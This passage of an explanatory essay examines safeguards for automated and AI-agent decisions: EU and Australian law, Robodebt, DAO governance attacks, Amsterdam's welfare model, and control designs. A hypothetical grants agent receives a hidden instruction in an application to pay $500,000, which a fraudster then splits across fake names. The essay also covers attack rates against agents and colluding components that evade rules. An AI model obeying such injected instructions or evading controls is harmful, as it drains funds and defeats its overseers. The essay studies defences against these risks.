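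An agency therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an official approve an agent's recommendations. But the ruling leaves open exactly how much independent thought is enough, and an appellant would need to know how officials actually use the agent.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. The case concerned a woman who had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The company that assessed her had to give an understandable explanation of how it had used her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but saying how different data would have changed the result might help. An AI agent could easily find this out by rerunning the case with different data, and this would be better evidence than the agent's own account of its reasoning. The court also held that a company claiming its method is a trade secret must give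 the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. Someone seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Green's criticism applies here too, because telling people to watch for automation bias doesn't ensure they will notice a mistake.

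Article 22 already applies, but most of the high-risk duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for benefits systems, among others, until 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, take effect on 2 August 2028.

### Australia after Robodebt

Australia's home-care assessors still can't override the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets older people's funding. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it is not an AI agent, but a government could also bar staff from overriding an agent's decisions. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that senators learned the decision to remove the override was made before the 2024–25 budget.

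By July 2026 the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide gives the outcomes of 541 reviews: 92 confirmed the original decision and 132 changed it or set it aside, while 215 applicants withdrew and 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers changed or set aside 59% of the decisions they ruled on. Asking for a review could therefore help, but some of the changes may have corrected only the answers fed into the algorithm, not how the algorithm used them.

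In October the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the department had run the system unreasonably (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The Ombudsman wanted officials to be able to replace a result with their own decision if it was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department defended standard assessments as a fair way to share limited money, and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The Ombudsman had not tested whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, so the findings don't show how many people received too little care. A Senate committee has also called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides (Yesil, *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, 2026). The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

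A general law for automated decisions is further away. The royal commission on Robodebt recommended one in 2023, and a public consultation ended in January 2025. Only 20 people answered its survey, but 18 of them thought being able to ask for a review was very important, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government made the Attorney-General responsible for developing the framework.

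Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. It would require human override for high-risk decisions and a right to fast review, according to her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). An article on her website said the government was working on its own safeguards and so was unlikely to support the bill.

The government's disability bill allows computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. This could lead to the use of language models, since such judgements are hard to write as fixed rules. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, warned that automated disability decisions would become harder to review.

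Many people also don't know that software was used in their case. iTnews reports that Australia's information regulator checked the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed using automation. From 10 December 2026, agencies and companies covered by the Privacy Act must describe such uses in their privacy policies. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains that the duty can apply even when a human makes the final decision. The duty is therefore broader than Article 22, but claimants won't be able to learn from a privacy policy whether software decided their own case.

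### Who answers for an agent's mistake?

An AI agent is not a legal person, so someone it harms has to make a claim against a person or organisation behind it. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after travelling. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800.

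Governments don't always have to honour computer-generated statements. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax official used a computer template to produce a letter telling a man that a single payment would settle his debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office later demanded the interest. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision to waive the interest, because no official had actually decided to waive it. A claimant could have the same trouble relying on an AI agent's promise.

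Parliament can solve this problem by specifying who is legally treated as making a system's decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) requires express legal authority before a system makes an administrative decision under legislation. Australian statutes generally treat the result as the decision of a named person, usually a minister or agency head. The claimant then has a decision to appeal and someone to appeal against, although the named person doesn't necessarily have to pay for the harm.

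The agent's supplier may not have to pay either. A new EU directive on defective products, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost through a wrongly refused benefit.

Responsibility becomes harder to trace when agents from several organisations work together. Suppose a tax office's agent misreads a payslip and sends the wrong income to a benefits agency's agent, which stops a payment. The benefits agency can say it followed the information it received, and the tax office can say it made no decision about benefits. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that such interactions can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. The claimant needs one agency to accept responsibility for the whole decision.

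Members of an unregistered DAO may owe its debts, and the regulator's definition of a member in the Ooki case included anyone who had voted. Under that definition, someone who set up an AI agent to vote for them and then forgot about it might become liable for decisions they never read. Courts do not appear to have ruled on this, though a judge could reasonably hold people responsible for an agent they chose to use.

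### Could AI make appeals easier?

AI could give claimants the kind of help with appeals that many people in Idaho lacked. A language model could explain the notice, point out that it gave no real reason, list the evidence to request and draft the appeal. It could do this in the claimant's own language and at any hour.

More appeals could make a bad rule less profitable for an agency. If AI helped ten times as many wrongly billed people to appeal and win, the agency would give up about ten times as much money. A tribunal that sees the same error hundreds of times is also more likely to realise that the rule itself is wrong.

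However, the same tools also make weak appeals easy to write. Boughey (2026) observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. If a tribunal that can decide 5,000 cases a year receives 15,000, its backlog grows by 10,000 every year, and claimants with strong cases wait longer. The tribunal may then be tempted to let a model decide appeals as well.

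An agency's own explanations could instead discourage justified appeals. A clear and sympathetic letter might persuade a person who was wrongly refused that appealing is pointless, even if the stated reason had nothing to do with the decision. A fall in appeals after an agency introduces an AI agent would therefore be poor evidence that its decisions had improved.

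## Which safeguards have worked?

Delays and vetoes have the best record, because DAOs have relied on them against real attackers. Most safeguards designed for AI agents are still proposals or have been tested only in the lab.

### Delays

In early 2020, anyone who won a vote at MakerDAO, then the largest lending service on Ethereum, could take its money immediately. Holders of its MKR token voted by locking up tokens in support of a contract, and the contract with the most support controlled all the borrowers' collateral. The software could make a newly elected contract wait before taking control, but MakerDAO had set that delay to zero.

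In *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020), Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues calculated the cost of attacking MakerDAO. The leading contract often had fewer than 50,000 MKR voting for it, worth about $27.5 million, while the collateral included some $470 million of ether. With a flash loan, an attacker could in principle have borrowed the votes, taken the collateral and repaid the loan for about $15 in fees, but the lending pools did not yet hold enough money. The researchers warned MakerDAO on 7 February, and MakerDAO announced a 24-hour delay on 21 February.

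MakerDAO's one-day delay meant that stolen collateral could no longer arrive in time to repay a flash loan. It also gave members time to react, and holders of 50,000 MKR could shut the system down. Researchers had only simulated the theft, so the delay closed a known route but was not tested by a real attacker. It was still better than MakerDAO's previous protection. After a blog post described the idea in late 2019, one holder, who had enough tokens to carry out the theft alone, made an attack harder by locking up about 66,000 MKR, but withdrew the tokens a month later.

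A delay helps only if somebody uses it to stop a harmful proposal. In early 2026 an attacker proposed replacing two of the main contracts behind hyUSD, a token on the Reserve platform that had been dormant for over a year. Hypernative (2026), the security firm whose monitoring service raised the alarm, reports that about $80,000 was at risk, plus members' staked tokens. Reserve's developers checked the proposal and warned people on Telegram. Members staked enough tokens against it to outweigh the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours.

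*The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (Hypernative, 2026) compares the hyUSD case with BonkDAO's loss a few months later and attributes the different outcomes to time. But BonkDAO's proposal was public for six days before the money moved, and hyUSD's members needed only one day to defeat the one they faced. BonkDAO lacked someone who noticed the hidden transfer and could rally votes against it. Hypernative sells monitoring, so it has an interest in this explanation, but Term Finance's depositors also lost money during a seven-day delay that hardly anyone was watching.

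If an institution delayed its AI agent's decisions, someone would need to read them before they took effect. The institution would also have to stop the agent from changing the delay, since an attacker got approval to cut Term Finance's delay to zero.

### Vetoes

A veto lets a few people stop a decision without first winning a vote. Pahari and colleagues found that someone could block the proposal in all five failed token-buying attacks, but that Yuan Finance's veto holder let an attack through. If Yuan Finance was among the ten token-buying attacks, attackers failed in five of the six cases with a veto and in none of the other four. There are very few cases, and DAOs careful enough to appoint a veto holder may also have had more watchful members.

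Pahari and colleagues conclude from Yuan's loss that veto holders must follow every open proposal. Veto holders can manage this in a DAO that votes a few times a month, but an AI agent might make hundreds of decisions a day.

A veto also gives its holders power over honest proposals, as a recent dispute at ENS, the naming service, showed. At times, an attacker could have tripled their money by buying enough votes to take the ENS treasury. ENS says members could cancel a malicious proposal only through the same slow procedure an attacker would use. In July 2024, they created a Security Council of eight people, any four of whom could cancel an approved proposal. The council could not propose or change anything. ENS's document *Security Council* lists the permitted grounds for a veto, such as malicious intent or a breach of the DAO's constitution. After two years, anyone could trigger a function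 that ended the council's power.

In summer 2026, members of the ENS DAO voted against renewing its security council, by 3.86 million votes to 1.14 million (Tally, 2026). Co-founder Nick Johnson cast the deciding votes, according to The Defiant's *ENS Community Member Proposes Dissolving DAO After Founder Blocks Security Council Renewal*, and one delegate complained that the DAO looked "captured". The Defiant's *ENS DAO Votes to Seat New Security Council* reports that Johnson then put a newly elected council to a vote. Members approved it days before the old council's power ran out (ENS, 2026).

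The plan for the new council, summarised in ENS's *Voting Period Bulletin*, required five signatures instead of four. That makes the veto harder to misuse, but four absent members can now disable it instead of five. The council had to seek fresh consent because of the expiry date, which also gave leverage to the one person with enough votes to refuse.

### A trial that ended in cancellation

Amsterdam tested and then abandoned Smart Check, a model meant to select which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city hoped the model would help it investigate fewer people and find more errors.

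Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how carefully the developers worked. They chose a type of model that let staff inspect its scoring, and they left out nationality and gender. They also consulted a council of benefit recipients and advocates, which persuaded them to drop age as well. The council still opposed the whole project, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

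The developers also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained these results for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged wrongly, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch people by the measure in the second row and unfair to Dutch people by the measure in the third. The city chose to equalise the second-row measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports notes that when groups differ in how often their applications need investigating, making one measure fairer makes others less fair.

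The city tested the model on recent applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as other applicants. Human caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. The developers retrained the model, giving less weight to past cases in which people with a non-Western nationality had made errors, and most of the gap disappeared.

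In 2023 the city tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding real errors, and now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often. Some of the team wanted another year to improve it, but in November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, cancelled it.

Amsterdam's live trial exposed a bias that earlier tests had missed, at an estimated cost of €535,000. It could do so because the city had decided beforehand what to measure and the model's future depended on the result, as already announced in the Dutch Algorithm Register. Robodebt's officials also ran trials and learned that most people did not respond, but they went ahead anyway. Cancelling the Amsterdam model still did not give residents a fair system, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had just measured.

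An agency that tested an AI agent this way would have to repeat the trial whenever the supplier updated the model, because an update could reverse the agent's bias, as retraining did with Smart Check.

### Caps, pauses and expiry dates

A spending cap limits a loss even if nobody notices the attack. In March 2026, someone obtained a single key to Resolv, which issues a dollar token, and used it to create about 80 million unbacked tokens (c4lvin, 2026, *Reflections on the Resolv Protocol Exploit*). A low daily limit on new tokens, built into a contract that the key could not change, would have prevented most of that.

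Reserve limits how fast people can create or redeem its tokens. After an attack on the exchange Curve, a proposal on Tally recommended cutting one token's fixed creation limit from $1 million to $250,000. The attack had not affected Reserve's tokens, so the proposed cut was a precaution and provides little evidence of how well such limits work.

Some projects let one party stop operations quickly but not restart them. When the lending project Resupply lost $10 million, its "guardian" blocked new borrowing in the affected market and paused withdrawals from the insurance pool. Resupply required a vote of its members to lift the pause. The guardian could not recover the money, but it could prevent further losses. Resupply says its software can also restrict each such role to particular functions and impose a waiting period between pauses. An institution could give the same limited power to an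 AI agent that looks for fraud.

A pause can still do permanent harm. A benefits agency can restart a payment that its agent stopped, but by then the claimant may have lost their home. Agencies should therefore judge whether an action is reversible by what happens to the claimant, not by whether the software can undo it.

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) suggests another kind of cap, on the number of actions an agent can take in a row without human involvement, because individually harmless actions can add up to harm. The limit would rise only as shorter sequences proved safe. This proposal has not been tested.

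An expiry date makes an institution decide whether to continue an arrangement. Arbitrum lent Event Horizon its votes for only a year, though members took most of them back sooner. The failed proposal to renew the ENS Security Council, made by avsa.eth, in *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*, sensibly allowed only a DAO vote to extend the council's term. An AI agent should not be able to renew its own mandate either.

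### Designs for AI agents

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, starts from the way institutions already control doctors. Nobody monitors a doctor's reasoning, but prescribing a controlled drug requires a valid licence and a check for dangerous interactions. Similarly, an AI agent could plan as it liked but could not carry out a high-risk action without independent evidence. Suppose an agent wants to reclaim a benefit:

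1. The agent declares what it intends to do, and a conventional program gives it a unique number and a list of the evidence required.
2. The agent asks independent sources, such as the person's employer, to confirm one fact each. Every source adds a digital signature covering both its answer and the number, so the agent cannot forge the answer or reuse it in another case.
3. The program checks the signatures and expiry dates, then applies a fixed rule to the facts. It refuses if anything is missing.
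4. If the rule is satisfied, the program issues the demand and keeps the evidence for later inspection.

A rule requiring proof of earnings for each fortnight would have blocked most of Robodebt's false debts. But if officials had written a rule that accepted an annual average, the program would have enforced that instead. Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges this limit and two others. A source can sign a false statement, much as the only verifier on KelpDAO's bridge confirmed a false message, and an agent can reach a harmful goal through steps that are each allowed. Salfeld-Nebgen has built a demonstration but does not report a trial in a working institution.

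*VeriWeave Govern* (2026) describes a less rigid version, which sends an action to a human reviewer if evidence is missing or no rule applies. That would help people with unusual cases if the agency employed enough reviewers.

Other designs divide power so that no single component can both propose an action and approve it. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested such a system on 313 cases. The system cut successful attacks from 98.3% to 7.7% but wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks. Much of the improvement came from restricting what the agent could reach on the computer, since 30.8% of attacks succeeded without that restriction. The test covered computer tasks, not decisions about people.

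*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes dividing power across a whole economy of agents. The agents would write the detailed rules as smart contracts, conventional software would carry them out, and people would settle disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehaved. People would also write the basic rules, which agents could not change. Ruan and Zhang planned an experiment with up to 1,000 agents but had not yet chosen the main AI model for it. Their design would bring back an old problem, because smart contracts apply mistakes exactly as written.

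*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) points out that dividing power does little good if the parts can work together to evade the rules. Its design requires two people to approve the agents' rules and gives the agents no way to edit them. Existing networks of agents have few institutional safeguards. In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) looked for 64 institutional functions among the agents that use OpenClaw and found at most 19% of them, and nothing coordinated those that existed.

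An agent could also refuse illegal orders itself, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in *Law-Following AI* (2025), published in the *Fordham Law Review*. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they argue that the law already expects human agents to obey it whatever their employer wants, because otherwise employers could profit from harm by ordering someone else to cause it. An AI agent has no such duty, so they want developers to build one into it.

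Such an agent might have refused to send Robodebt's bills, but only if it had judged income averaging illegal years before the government conceded the point. In the Netherlands it would have made no difference for most of the childcare benefits affair, because until October 2019 the highest court held that the law required parents to repay everything. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that many laws depend on a person's intent, and that conduct harmless in people may be harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or scale.

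### A grants agent with four safeguards

Suppose a charity lets an AI agent award its grants. The agent can give each applicant up to $10,000 and spend no more than $50,000 a week. Every payment waits seven days, during which any two of the five trustees can cancel it. Rejected applicants can appeal to a person who can overrule the agent.

A fraudster hides an instruction in an application telling the agent to pay $500,000. The per-payment cap blocks the payment even if the agent obeys. The fraudster then sends five applications under different names, each for $10,000. Each request is within the cap, so the agent might have to compare them to spot the fraud. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) makes the general point that the implications of one step depend on the steps before it. The weekly cap limits the loss to $50,000, but that week's honest applicants get nothing.

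If the fraudster repeats this every week and the trustees notice at the end of the third week, the agent will have approved $150,000. Of that, $100,000 will be gone, but the delay lets the trustees cancel the last $50,000. If they never look, the delay and the veto won't save any money. Five applications a week are easy to read, but if the agent made 500 grants of $100, the trustees would probably stop reading them, and a fraudster could safely ask for small sums. Even trustees who kept reading might miss a fraud if they saw only the agent's summaries.

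The agent also turns down 40 honest applicants because it misreads their accounts. The cap, the delay and the veto apply only to payments, so they don't help these applicants. If four people appeal and win, the other 36 still have no grant unless the charity looks for similar cases. The trustees could find such errors sooner by checking a random sample of refusals every month.

The safeguards can cause harm too. A family whose home has burned down can't wait seven days. The charity could let the agent pay emergency grants of up to $500 immediately, within a total of $2,000 a week. Fraudsters would invent emergencies, but they could take at most $2,000 a week that way, whereas Beanstalk's emergency procedure let an attacker take everything at once. Two trustees might also veto a grant because they dislike the applicant, so applicants should be able to appeal to someone who is not a trustee.

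Finally, suppose the charity requires applicants to provide two years of accounts, which shuts out every new organisation. The agent applies the rule correctly, and the person who hears appeals has to apply it too. If the agent's mandate expired each year, the trustees could review whom the agent had turned down, and why, before renewing the mandate.
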